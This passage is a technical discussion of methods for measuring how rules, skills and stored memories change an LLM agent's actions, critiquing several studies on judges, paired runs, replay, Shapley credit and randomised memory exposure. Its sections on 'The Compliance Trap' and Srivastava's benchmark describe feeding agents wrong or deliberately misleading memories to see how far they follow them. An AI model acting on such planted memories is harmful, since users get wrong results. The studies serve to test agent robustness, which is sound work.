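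An engineer could measure this by taking the 100 runs recorded without the migration rule and inserting the rule into copies of those records, as if the agent had received it. The judge would then be asked whether the rule influenced the schema check. In 72 of the runs the agent ran the check first without having the rule, so any influence the judge reports in those runs is a false positive.

Suppose the judge credits the rule in 50 of those 72 runs (69%) and in 65 of the 90 conforming runs that had the rule (72%). Its verdicts would barely distinguish the two groups. If it credited the rule in 5 of the 72 (7%) and 30 of the 90 (33%), its verdicts would be much more informative. The test would probably still miss some errors, because an agent that never received the rule will not cite it. The test therefore cannot show how often the judge mistakes a citation of the rule for proof that the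 rule affected what the agent did.

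## Comparing two trajectories to find what a rule changed

A judge that reads one trajectory has to guess what the agent would have done without the rule. A second trajectory, recorded on the same task without the rule, shows one example of what the agent does without it. An engineer can then compare the two, but still has to work out which differences the rule caused.

### After the first difference

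Suppose both runs begin with the same edit to a migration. With the rule, the agent runs the schema check, finds a missing column and repairs the migration, and the tests pass. Without the rule, it runs the tests immediately, gets three failures and reads error messages for ten steps. The two records differ at almost every step, but the rule may have changed only the decision to run the schema check, with the later differences arising because the agent saw different results after that.

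The first difference between two trajectories may also be due to chance. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) ran four models on 100 tasks ten times each, changing nothing between runs. Pairs of Llama runs agreed 38% of the time at the first step and 13% at the third, while pairs of Claude runs still agreed 74% of the time at the second. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) studied agents that call software tools and found that 60% of the divergence between runs with the same setup began in the first two steps. An early split between a run with a rule and a run without it is therefore weak evidence that the rule caused the split.

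Removing the schema check from the recorded run and working out what would have followed avoids a second run, but it assumes that the agent's later actions would have stayed the same. In practice, an uncaught error could change those actions. *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) estimates the value of an agent's components in roughly this way and treats its estimates as optimistic for this reason.

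### The next action and the whole run

A full rerun without the rule measures the rule's total effect, which includes every consequence of the decisions it changed. A narrower test replays the history unchanged up to one decision and compares only what the agent would do next:

$$\Delta_t(a) = P(a \mid h_t, \text{rule}) - P(a \mid h_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is everything else in the model's input at step $t$, and $a$ is a possible action. Both probabilities are conditioned on the same history, so earlier differences can't affect the comparison. The agent doesn't have to carry out the action.

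A rule's effect on the agent's next action can differ widely from its effect on the result. Without the rule, the agent might run the tests, see an odd error and run the schema check one step later. The rule then has a large effect on the next action and almost none on the result. The effect on the next action also depends on when the agent gets the rule. If the agent gets it when about to list the project's files, it will probably list them either way, and the rule's influence will appear only after the edit.

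Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reflection to Co-Evolution*, measured next-action effects on a large scale. After each task, their agent picks out the decisions that mattered and writes a lesson from each one. The software then returns to that decision and computes the probabilities of the available actions with and without the lesson. The size of the shift is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

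$$M = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(P \,\|\, \bar{P}) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(P' \,\|\, \bar{P})$$

$P$ and $P'$ are the two sets of probabilities, $\bar{P}$ is their average, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far one set is from another. The result ranges from 0 bits, when the lesson changes nothing, to 1 bit, when no action has a nonzero probability in both sets.

Most of 2,785 lessons from simulated household chores barely changed the action probabilities, even though each was tested on the decision that had inspired it. But for these chores the software scored only the first token of each action, which is roughly the verb, so a lesson that changed "take the mug" to "take the plate" would appear to have no effect.

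Some of the lessons that had an effect made a good action more likely or a bad one less likely, and others did the opposite. With Qwen3.5-27B, the agent completed 61.2% of 402 new chores with no memory, 73.4% when it kept every lesson, and 74.9% when it kept only lessons that shifted an action's likelihood by a large enough amount. Success reached 96.3% when the shift also had to favor an action the model judged good in hindsight or discourage one it judged bad. The direction of a lesson's effect was therefore a much better guide to its value than the size.

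A small shift can still matter. If the agent's only options after the edit are the schema check and the tests, raising the probability of the check from 0.72 to 0.90 is a shift of about 0.04 bits. Yin and colleagues discard lessons from good decisions if the shift is below 0.05 bits, so their filter would discard the migration rule.

Researchers sometimes try to split a step's total effect into a direct part and a part that works through later decisions. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) defines the direct part as the effect of changing one step while keeping every later action as recorded. A step can have almost no direct effect but a large total effect if it changes the agent's later choices.

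Forcing later actions can produce runs that make little sense. If an engineer removes the schema check but forces the rest of the record, the agent repairs a missing column it never learned about. In Mahale's artificial example, a later step copies an earlier one 90% of the time. When the earlier step changes, the system would have chosen the forced later action only 10% of the time. Mahale therefore recommends reporting how plausible the forced actions are, and treating the division as a rough bound when they are implausible.

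### Counterfactual Trace Auditing

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare whole runs automatically in *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills*. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 49 tasks from SWE-Skills-Bench, a benchmark of software skills by Han and colleagues, once with the skill and once without it for each task.

The software first turns each log into a list of reading, writing, executing, searching and thinking events. It then groups the events into phases. Orientation is everything before the first write, and implementation is the writing. Validation covers tests and builds, debugging covers edits after a failed test, and finalization covers whatever follows a successful test.

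Next it lines up the phases of the two runs by dynamic time warping, a method for matching sequences that unfold at different speeds. One phase may match several in the other run, so a run with two rounds of debugging can line up with a run that had one. Each matched pair scores 0 if the phases have the same type and 1 if they don't, and the method finds the alignment with the lowest total score that keeps both sequences in order.

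Within matched phases, the software pairs passages of reasoning that use similar words, giving rare words more weight. It leaves passages unpaired if their similarity score is below 0.5 out of 1. It then compares the actions that followed each paired passage. If the agent wrote "now I should verify this change" in both runs but then did the schema check in one and the tests in the other, the software would pair the two passages and record a divergence.

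A divergence record can mean that the agent acted on different files, wrote different content to the same file, got a different outcome from a similar action, or took an action in only one run. An extra pass looks for files that the agent wrote with the skill but never touched without it, which account for 112 of the 696 divergences.

Finally, fixed rules check each divergence for five patterns. The counts below follow from the published averages.

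| Pattern | What the software looks for | Researchers' view | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural scaffolding | The agent follows a sequence of steps from the skill and omits a step without it | Helpful | 11 |
| Edge-case prompting | The agent adds a safeguard that the skill lists | Helpful | 186 |
| Redundant exploration | The agent does more work and ends with nearly the same result | Neutral | 42 |
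| Surface anchoring | The agent copies text from the skill that does not suit the project | Harmful | 184 |
| Concept bleed | The agent adds material from the skill that the task did not ask for | Harmful | 99 |

A divergence can have several labels or none. There were 522 labels in total, but the average pass rate rose by only 0.3 percentage points and stayed the same on 45 of the 49 tasks. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the skills substantially changed the agent's behaviour but not its pass rate. A ceiling effect explains part of this contrast. Without the skill, the agent already passed at least 90% of the tests on 37 tasks, and 415 of the labels came from those tasks.

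### How many of the differences came from the skills?

Zhou and colleagues had one run per condition and did not compare two runs without the skill, so their study cannot show whether the skill caused the differences between the trajectories. They call their contrast descriptive and say it is not a causal estimate.

The missing comparison, between two runs without the skill, would be easy to add. The software found 14.2 divergences per task between the runs with and without the skill. If it found ten per task between two runs without the skill, only about four per task would need the skill as an explanation. If it found one or two, most of the 696 divergences would need that explanation.

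Some of the published evidence is compatible with a lot of chance variation, because even identical runs tend to split early. In that evidence, 84% of the divergences fell in orientation and implementation, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that skills mainly change what the agent attends to early on.

The token counts are also odd. On three tasks, the run with the skill used between 1% and 11% as many tokens as the run without it, with an equal or slightly higher pass rate. A difference that large seems more likely to come from an unusual baseline run or an accounting error than from the skill.

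The labels that depend on the skill's text are harder to attribute to chance. For surface anchoring, at least three consecutive words from the skill must appear in something the agent wrote and be absent from the run without the skill. But a skill about Bash scripts will contain phrases that a competent programmer might write anyway, and one run without the skill is a small sample of what the agent might write.

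These copies were also probably not all harmful. On one task about Bash scripts, the software found ten cases of surface anchoring while the pass rate rose by 18.2 points. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that some of the copied text was correct. Nobody has checked the labels against human judgements.

The method also missed what may be the clearest harm. With the skill, the pass rate on a prompt engineering task fell from 100% to 80%, the only drop in the study. The skill's last instruction was to commit and document the work, and the agent stopped there. Without the skill, it went on to validate its work. The software recorded nine divergences on this task but labeled none of them. Its extra pass searches for files the agent wrote only with the skill, but not for checks the agent made only without it.

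An agent can stop early by chance, but this one stopped where the skill's procedure ended, so the explanation is persuasive. I would use the 696 records as a list of places to look, not as a count of what the skills changed.

### Showing a memory early, late or throughout

Researchers can learn more from paired runs by controlling when the agent sees a memory. In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) gave web-browsing agents short passages of advice, some helpful and some wrong. For a task that involved reviewing a product, the wrong advice was to start from the account dashboard and avoid the product's page.

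The agent saw the passage only at the first step (early), at every step (persistent), or from the third step onwards (late). Early exposure helps separate causes from consequences because the passage is gone after the first step, so it can affect later actions only through what the agent has already done or written. With persistent exposure, the agent may be responding to the passage again at each step.

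The researchers divide a memory's influence into three stages. Entry is whether the memory changes the first action it could affect. Propagation is whether that change carries forward into later actions, which they estimate by comparing persistent exposure to the memory with early exposure. Recovery is whether the agent gets back on course after the memory diverts it.

To measure entry, Gemini 3 Flash compared the agent's first action with the advice and with the agent's first action in the run without memory. The action counted as compliance only if it fitted the advice better than the action without memory did. This is stricter than checking only whether the action aligns with the advice, which would also credit the memory with actions the agent would have taken anyway.

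The table shows the results of persistent wrong advice on up to 77 WebArena tasks. The two middle columns cover only the tasks where the agent complied.

| Model | First action followed the advice | Success without the advice | Success with it | Diverted runs that returned to the original path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 63% | 23.4% | 21.3% | 32.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 63% | 38.1% | 30.9% | 31.4% |
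| Qwen3.5-9B | 69% | 26.4% | 17.0% | 12.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% | 46.3% | 27.8% | – |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 66% | 49.0% | 23.5% | 13.0% |

All five models followed the wrong advice about equally often, but it lowered the stronger models' success rates more. Chen and colleagues call this the compliance trap. Part of the difference arises because a model that solves 23% of tasks cannot lose 25 percentage points. The drop was statistically clear only for Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-27B.

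There is good evidence for propagation in one model, Qwen3.5-27B. Its success rate fell 2.4 times as much with persistent exposure as with early exposure, a significant difference. The evidence on recovery is more mixed than the paper suggests when it calls recovery weak. The two Qwen models rarely returned to their original path after wrong advice, but the Gemma models did in almost a third of cases, slightly more often than after helpful advice.

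Recovery is also an unreliable measure. A run counts as recovered if its actions match the run without memory again, so an agent that finds a different correct route does not count as recovered. An agent can also return to the original path too late to complete the task and still count as recovered.

The 77 tasks may exaggerate the harm, because the researchers chose tasks on which early advice had changed the result for at least one of the Qwen models. To address this, they built 231 longer browser tasks without that selection. On these tasks, persistent wrong advice lowered success by 9.5 to 26.0 points in four models, while advice from an unrelated task changed success by at most 2.6 points. The harm therefore came mainly from what the passages advised rather than from the extra text.

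An engineer could delete the migration rule from the agent's input after the agent makes its first plan. If the agent still runs the check as often as it does when the rule stays in its input, the plan is probably enough to preserve the rule's effect.

### Adding a third run

In the study of skills described earlier, Jiang and colleagues compared three runs of each task. In the first, the agent had no earlier experience. In the second, it received cleaned-up records of earlier attempts at the same task, which the researchers call workflow memory. In the third, it received a skill distilled from those same attempts. The third run helps separate the value of the experience from the value of turning it into a skill, although the records were also delivered differently, as part of the instructions rather than as a file in the agent's environment.

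Across 528 sets of three runs, agents succeeded in 59.1% of runs with no experience, 55.9% with the records and 61.9% with a skill. The success rate with a skill was 6.1 points higher than with the records (95% interval 0.8 to 11.4) and 2.8 points higher than with no experience (−2.3 to 8.0).

These intervals are probably too narrow because they come from only 88 tasks, each of which appears in six sets. Each set uses skills made from a different mixture of successful and failed attempts, but for each task, the researchers' rule for choosing runs seems to put the same run without experience in all six.

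In one set of trajectories, the task was to speed up an online shop, whose checkout had to finish within 800 milliseconds and still call an external service. With no experience, the agent produced a checkout that took 7 milliseconds but failed the test for calls to the service. With the records, it waited for two requests to finish before starting a third that needed only one of them, and the checkout took 915 milliseconds. The skill included an instruction to start a dependent request as soon as the result it needs is available. The agent did this, and the checkout took about 712 milliseconds and passed. The change in the code matches that specific instruction, so the skill plausibly guided it.

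The overall verdicts about guidance are much less convincing. A language model classified how each run had gone, after being given all three trajectories and their outcomes. The published percentages imply that it attributed about 325 of the 327 successes in the runs with skills to the skill. Yet the runs with no experience had 312 successes, only 15 fewer, so its verdicts are little help in identifying the runs where the skill made a difference.

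The judge also classified 10.4% of the runs with no experience as successes guided by a skill. These are false positives unless those agents found some other skill in their environment. The paper's main explanation, that skills mostly steady the agent's procedure (65.7% of cases) and rarely supply missing knowledge (4.5%), comes from the same judge, so this result weakens it.

Comparing success rates, which requires no judge, gives better evidence that the content of the skills mattered. On 26 command-line tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 50.0% of runs without a skill, 79.2% with skills distilled from five successful attempts, and 47.7% with skills distilled from five failed attempts. Both kinds of skill had the same format, so format alone can't explain the gap between them. However, the skills were distilled from attempts at the same tasks used in the test, so the better ones may have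 contained much of the solution.

### Replaying a run from a chosen step

Researchers can keep the record of one run up to a chosen step, change one thing there and let the agent continue, instead of comparing two complete runs. Everything before the change is then identical. Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) used this method in *Bridge Evidence* to find out which documents a search agent needs.

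The researchers' agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B, answers questions by searching Wikipedia up to four times and reading about ten passages after each search. They deleted each passage in turn from the step where the agent had read it, then reran the steps that followed. They measured the changes in the quality of the next search (a next-action effect) and in the final answer and the number of searches (total effects). They combined these three changes into one score for the passage's causal usefulness.

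They compared this with the passage's static usefulness, which is how much it improves the answer of a model that sees only the passage and the question. One question was which party Hawaii's sixth governor belonged to. An early passage gave the governor's name, Linda Lingle, but not her party. It had no static usefulness, but the agent needed the name for its next search.

Across 23,322 deletions, the two scores were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.026. About 36% of the passages, which the researchers call bridge documents, looked useless on their own but seemed to help the agent.

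The 36% figure adds little to the correlation. Only 3.3% of passages had any static usefulness, and 36.9% had a positive causal score. If the two scores were independent, 35.6% of passages would be bridge documents, and the actual figure was 35.7%. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point this out in their paper.

The causal scores may also contain a lot of noise. Deleting a passage could change the final answer completely, but gains and losses nearly cancelled out, leaving answers slightly better on average without the passage. Removing any passage alters the input, which may be enough to send the agent on a different search. Noise in either score pulls the correlation towards zero, so the evidence that static usefulness is a poor guide is weaker than it appears. The Lingle example is still convincing, because one can trace the name from the passage to the next search.

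The study needs a set of reruns from the same step with nothing deleted. Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that comparing a rerun only with the original record can mislead. When an agent redoes one step, it also redoes every later step, so even an irrelevant step can seem to matter. In Mahale's artificial example, the original run scored 1 and reruns from either of the first two steps averaged 0.5. Redoing the irrelevant first step therefore appeared to lower the score by 0.5, exactly as much as redoing the decisive second one. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues reduced this problem by setting the temperature to 0, but small changes in the input can still lead to different runs.

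Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, build the control into their score. They test whether a model can repair another agent's failed run by replacing one action:

$$\text{causal repair} = \frac{s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{own}}}{5}$$

The software first replays the actions before the chosen step in a simulated office and confirms that every observation matches the original run. The agent then continues from that step five times with the new action and five times with its original action, which is called a paired placebo. The numbers of successes in the two groups are $s_{\text{new}}$ and $s_{\text{own}}$.

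Their preliminary runs show why the placebo is necessary. They continued each recorded run five times from an early step with nothing changed. Of 65 recorded successes, 24 failed at least twice. Of 78 recorded failures, all on tasks that the agent usually failed, 16 succeeded at least twice. A single rerun of any of these 40 could easily have made a change with no effect look important. *HiMPO* (2026) uses a similar control for memory. It undoes one update to an agent's notes and compares the result with a continuation that starts from the same point but keeps the update.

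An engineer could test the migration rule by restoring the project and the agent's history to the moment after the edit, then running 50 continuations with the rule in the input and 50 without it. This avoids most of the noise from earlier steps, but it can miss the rule's influence on those steps. If the agent wrote at step 2 that it would run the schema check after the edit, that plan stays in the history when the engineer deletes the rule. The agent would then run the check in almost every continuation, with or without the rule, and the rule would appear to have no effect. Starting the replay at the step where the rule first entered the input would avoid this, but the continuations would be longer and vary more.

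## Crediting one rule among many

To replay a run without a rule, an engineer must know which rule to remove, and a memory system often delivers several at once. Suppose an agent does the schema check first in 72% of runs without a store of 20 rules and in 90% of runs with it. The migration rule may account for all 18 percentage points, several rules may share them, or one rule may add 30 points while another takes away 12. The total gain is the same in all three cases, but the rules the engineer should keep are different.

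### Two copies of one rule

An agent that writes a lesson after every task can easily store the same rule twice in different words. Suppose the store holds two copies of the migration rule and nothing else in it affects the check. The agent runs the check first with probability 0.72 if it has neither copy and 0.90 if it has one or both.

The simplest way to assign credit is leave-one-out, which removes one rule at a time from the full set. Let $v(S)$ be the probability of the check when the agent has the set of rules $S$, and let $N$ be the full set. The credit of rule $i$ is

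$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

Each copy gets 0.90 − 0.90 = 0, because the other copy is still there. An engineer who trusted both zeros and deleted both copies would lose all 18 points. (This is the overdetermination problem again, with a second copy in place of the README.)

Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this. Imagine adding the rules one at a time in a random order and crediting each with the change it makes when it arrives. A rule's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

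$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $n$ is the number of rules. Whichever copy arrives first adds 0.18, and the other then adds nothing. Each copy comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.09. Shapley values always add up to the total effect of the store.

However, very different stores can have the same Shapley values. In the "both needed" column below, one rule might say that migrations need a preflight step, and the other might say that this step is the schema check.

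| | Two copies | Both needed | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check with neither rule | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Check with either rule alone | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Check with both rules | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Credit per rule, leave-one-out | 0 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Credit per rule, tested alone | 0.18 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Credit per rule, Shapley | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Leave-one-out is better for deciding whether to delete a rule, provided the engineer retests the remaining rules after each deletion. Shapley values are better for dividing the credit for a total, but deleting every rule whose value falls below a threshold is risky. Ten copies of the migration rule would get 0.018 each, so an engineer who deleted everything below 0.02 would delete all ten.

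Shapley values also require far more runs than leave-one-out. With a store of 20 rules and 100 runs per set of rules, leave-one-out needs $n+1 = 21$ sets, or 2,100 runs. Exact Shapley values need all $2^n = 1{,}048{,}576$ sets, or more than 100 million runs. Sampling 50 random orders of the rules would reduce the number of sets to below a thousand, but that is still almost 100,000 runs.

### Switching rules and episodes on and off

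Testing every combination becomes practical if the engineer sorts the stored text into a few groups. Two groups give only four combinations, and a factorial design tests them all. Yuan, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *RPMS*, used this design to separate the effects of a hand-written rule manual from those of a memory of episodes the agent had collected on practice tasks. They ran the comparison on 134 simulated household chores and, with a different model, on 241 attempts at simulated science experiments.

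| What the agent received | Chores completed (Llama 3.1 8B) | Average science score out of 100 (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 35.8% | 44.9 |
| Episodes only | 41.0% | 46.0 |
| Rules only | 50.7% | 51.3 |
| Both | 59.7% | 54.0 |

The rules helped with the chores. With the rules alone, the agent completed 36 tasks it had failed without them and failed 16 it had completed (p = 0.008). Shapley values computed from the table attribute 16.8 points of the 23.9-point gain to the rules and 7.1 to the episodes.

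Yuan and colleagues point out that episodes and rules together gained more than the sum of their separate gains, which suggests that each makes the other more useful. The excess is only five tasks, so it could easily be chance. The total also combines opposite patterns from different kinds of chore. On the 18 tasks that involved examining an object under a lamp, the agent completed 10 with neither, 2 with episodes alone, 6 with rules alone and 12 with both.

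The 24 tasks that involved putting one object somewhere look much more like the case of two copies. The agent completed 8 without episodes or rules, 17 with only episodes, 18 with only rules, and 19 with both. Leave-one-out would credit the episodes with one task and the rules with two, although together they added 11.

The two groups overlap in content. The agent collected its episodes while using the rule manual, and 157 of the 233 entries are lessons from failures, each with a corrective rule attached. So the "episodes only" condition still gave the agent some rules.

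How much credit the episodes deserve also depends on how the software handles conflicts between episodes and rules. When it passed everything to the model, the agent completed 64 chores, 4 fewer than with rules alone. When it removed episodes that contradicted a rule and attached warnings to doubtful ones, the agent completed 80, 12 more than with rules alone. Yuan and colleagues published a paired test only for a version that attached warnings without removing anything. In that test, adding episodes led the agent to complete 28 tasks it had failed with rules alone and fail 25 it had completed, so the episodes made no clear difference.

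For larger models, the paper compares only the full system with the baseline. Success on the chores rose from 72.4% to 88.1% with Llama 3.1 70B and from 86.6% to 98.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. These gains of 15.7 and 11.9 points are smaller than the 8B model's 23.9, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have gained at most 13.4. It is unknown how much of either model's gain came from the rules and how much from the episodes. The full system also added a summary of the agent's goal, its location and what it was holding, which may account for some of the gain.

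A factorial design that switches rules on and off as a group can show whether the group had an effect, but not which rules in it did. In one successful run, the agent had to heat an apple and cited a rule that heating is a single step and the object stays in the hand. But the worked example in every prompt, including the baseline's, already showed an agent heating an egg this way. To find out whether this rule mattered, Yuan and colleagues would have had to switch it on and off separately.

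### Showing memories at random

An alternative is to vary many memories at once, at random, and compare the results over many runs. Behnam and Wang (2026) did this in *Causal Memory Policy* for systems that answer questions about long conversations, using Gemini 3.7 Flash.

They start from the premise that ordinary logs can't be used to measure the value of a memory the system never retrieves. A retriever ranks the stored texts and inserts the top few into the model's input. If a memory never ranks high enough for a question, the input is the same with or without that memory in the store. Comparing the two cases then gives a difference of zero, even if the memory contains the answer. An engineer could easily read that zero as "useless" and delete the memory.

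On the LongMemEval benchmark, the retriever never returned 61 of the 113 memories that questions required (54%), and on LoCoMo it missed 67%. Randomly deleting memories from the store does not solve the problem, because on LongMemEval the deletions left the retrieved text unchanged 52% of the time.

Behnam and Wang instead randomise what the model sees. Of the six places for memories in the input, the retriever fills most, and the software fills the rest with memories drawn at random from a pool. Each memory in the pool has a known probability $e_m$ of appearing this way. Its estimated effect is

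$$\hat{U}(m) = \frac{\sum_t Z_t Y_t / e_m}{\sum_t Z_t / e_m} - \frac{\sum_t (1-Z_t) Y_t / (1-e_m)}{\sum_t (1-Z_t) / (1-e_m)}$$

where $Z_t$ is 1 if the software showed memory $m$ in run $t$ and 0 if it did not, and $Y_t$ is the score of that run. The formula weights each run by one over the probability of what happened in it, so that rare conditions count fully. Here the probability is the same in every run, so the weights cancel and the estimate is just the average score with the memory minus the average score without it. The weights would matter if an engineer showed the migration rule more often on some tasks than on others.

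The estimate assumes that only the random draw decides which memories appear, and that every memory in the pool has some chance of appearing and some chance of being left out. It also assumes that the store affects the answer only through the text that reaches the model, and that one run does not affect the next. The last assumption would fail for an agent that writes new lessons as it goes.

Behnam and Wang tested the estimates by checking whether they were higher for memories that a question required than for other memories. In a random pair with one memory of each kind, the required memory had the higher estimate 66% of the time, compared with 54% when the researchers randomised the store instead. Guessing would give 50%. The improvement came almost entirely from memories that the retriever rarely or never retrieved. The two methods did equally well on memories it retrieved at least 80%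 of the time.

A figure of 66% is still modest, partly because most memories matter for very few questions. On LoCoMo, 77 of 109 required memories were relevant to only one question in 30, so averaging over all questions hid their effect. When the researchers estimated the effect separately for each question, the figure rose from 58% to 78%. But these estimates did not predict which memories would help with new questions, so Behnam and Wang do not offer them as a way to decide what to keep. A rule has an advantage because it usually states when it applies. An engineer can estimate the migration rule's effect on migrations alone and expect the rule to be relevant to the next migration.

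The researchers also made sure that the pool contained the required memories, a guarantee that a working system would lack. When they tried three practical ways to choose a pool, almost none of the required memories got in.

A good retriever delivers the migration rule on nearly every migration, so the logs contain hardly any migrations without it. The engineer would have to withhold the rule at random, say on one migration in five. Behnam and Wang gained little from adding forced omissions to their design, but most of the memories they were missing had never appeared at all, which is the opposite problem.

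Randomising many rules together takes fewer runs than leaving out one rule at a time. With 32 rules in the pool and two random places per run, each rule appears 100 times in 1,600 runs. If the rates are 0.90 with a rule and 0.72 without it, the 95% interval for its effect is about ±6 points. Leave-one-out with 100 runs per set would take 3,300 runs and give about ±11 points. With only 90 randomised runs, each rule appears five or six times and the interval widens to about ±26 points.

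Random exposure does not remove the problem of duplicates. If the other copy of the migration rule appears independently with probability $q$, each copy's expected credit is $0.18 \times (1-q)$. That is almost 0.18 if the other copy rarely appears, 0.09 if it appears half the time, and 0 if it always appears. A rule's credit therefore depends on which other rules appear and how often, and the engineer should report both with it.

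Rules that work only in combination are also hard to detect. On the LongMemEval questions, accuracy stayed near 0.2 until the model had every memory it needed, and then jumped to 0.73. If three essential memories were missing, showing the model one of them at random would make almost no difference.

### Testing candidates before using them

Srivastava (2026), in *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, tests memories just before the model answers. The software finds some candidates that seem relevant and has the model answer the question without memory. For each candidate, the model then answers with that memory alone and with an altered copy of it. The software scores the answers and keeps a memory if

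$$s_{\text{with}} - s_{\text{none}} > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad s_{\text{with}} - s_{\text{altered}} \ge 0$$

A memory fails the second condition only if an altered copy works better than the original. It passes even if altering it destroys the whole benefit, so the condition is not quite the test of the benefit's stability that Srivastava describes.

The test used GPT-4.1 and 87 questions about long conversations, each with useful, irrelevant and sometimes deliberately misleading memories. On a scale from 0 to 1, the method scored 0.846, compared with 0.429 without memory and 0.839 for a system that retrieved the three most similar memories. The method chose none of the 54 misleading memories, while the published rates imply that the similarity search chose 53. The similarity search still scored almost as high, so the misleading memories seem to have lowered its score very little.

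The method also scored the trial answers against the correct answer and used labels that marked some memories as harmful. An agent would not normally have the correct answer or the labels, so the zero is weak evidence that trial answers can expose a bad memory. On average, a useful memory raised the score by 0.307, an irrelevant one lowered it by 0.009 and a misleading one lowered it by 0.033. The last two figures may be close because the model got so few answers right without memory that a bad memory could not lower the score much.

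If each memory is tested alone, as in the "tested alone" row of the earlier table, both copies of a duplicated rule would pass, and two rules that work only together would both fail. These cases rarely arise in the benchmark, because it has 89 useful memories for 87 questions.

Srivastava's method gives a result for a specific question, but only for memories that the search has already proposed. Behnam and Wang's method can assess memories that a search would miss, but it needs many runs. Testing ten candidates with Srivastava's method takes 21 extra answers per question. A coding agent would have to complete a full run for each answer, so an engineer would need 21 copies of the project to test ten rules on one migration.

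### Scores within one trajectory

It is much cheaper to keep the recorded action and compute how probable it was with different parts of the input. Qian and colleagues, whose sentence scores came up earlier, begin with whole components of the trajectory, such as a user's message, a retrieved memory or the result of a command. They reveal the components to the model one at a time and measure how much each raises the log probability of the final action $a$:

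$$g_i = \log p(a \mid C_1, \ldots, C_i) - \log p(a \mid C_1, \ldots, C_{i-1})$$

The component with the largest gain is the most likely cause. The researchers then score each sentence in that component by removing it and by showing it alone.

In one of their examples, the agent was a financial adviser instructed to be very frugal. A user reported ignoring its advice and buying an expensive gaming laptop, which then helped the user earn $800. The user later asked about a $1,000 office chair, and the agent recommended it. The report about the laptop had the largest gain of any component, and the sentence about the $800 scored highest within it.

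These scores are more than an interpretation of the transcript, because the researchers change the model's input. The score for a removed sentence measures how far that sentence raised or lowered the probability of the recorded action, with the rest of the text before that action held fixed. It does not show what the agent would have done instead. If the agent ran the schema check by typing a script's name, removing the rule might make that exact command less likely and an equivalent one more likely. The score would reflect the drop in the first command's probability, even though the agent would still have run the check. The score also does not show whether the run would have reached the same point without the rule, or whether the task would have succeeded.

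The component gains are also weak because they depend on the order of events. With two copies of the migration rule, the first raises the probability of the check from 0.72 to 0.90, and the second adds nothing. These gains reflect only one order, while a Shapley value averages the credit over all of them.

A rule can also lose credit to text that the agent wrote because of it. If the agent reads the migration rule early and later writes "now I should run the schema check", the later sentence gets the large gain, even though the rule may have prompted it. The integrated-gradients scores of Zhao and colleagues could have the same problem.

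Qian and colleagues checked their method on eight trajectories from Llama-3.1-70B. Five people marked the sentences they thought most likely to have led to the action, and the researchers kept those that all five had chosen. The method's top sentence was among them 94% of the time, compared with 81% for leave-one-out. With so few trajectories, that gap may amount to only two cases. The larger problem is that people can judge only which sentence looks responsible, even if it had no effect, and no reruns checked the annotators' choices.

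The scores are still useful for deciding which rule to remove in a rerun. Computing them requires access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

### Influence without benefit

Measuring a rule's influence correctly does not show that the rule is worth keeping. For example, *SkillCycle* retired a rule for chores that involve two objects of the same kind. Removing the rule changed the probability of individual actions, but the direction of the change had little to do with success. The rule made one correct-looking move more likely in a run that failed and another more likely in a run that succeeded.

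The agent succeeded 9 times with the rule and 15 times without it, and did worse with it under all three random seeds (4 against 8, 3 against 4, and 2 against 3). The number of runs in each group is unpublished, so the success rates are unknown. The p-value for the total is between 0.03 and 0.31, depending on how many pairs of runs had different outcomes. The evidence favours dropping the rule, but not strongly.

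The explanation for the harm is less convincing. The language model that reviewed the rule concluded that it caused the agent to take back objects it had already delivered, but the rule told the agent never to do that. So the agent broke the rule when it took back the tissue box. The rule's mention of taking objects back may have suggested the idea, or the agent might have done the same thing without the rule. The counts can justify deleting a rule even though they don't show how it did harm.

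In a later round, SkillCycle tested ten proposed changes to the store, nine of them rewrites of existing rules. It tested a rewrite only if the rewrite measurably changed the probability of recorded actions. It then compared the revised store with and without each change, which is leave-one-out applied to edits. Only two of the ten changes rescued more tasks than they harmed, by 7 to 5 and by 7 to 3 in 48 pairs each. Margins that small could easily be due to chance, and if all ten edits were useless, several would probably do as well.

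The researchers run another test on the whole revised store instead of adding up these separate results, because changes that help individually may conflict when the agent receives them together. The revision in which they retired the two-object rule failed that test, and a later combination of changes passed.
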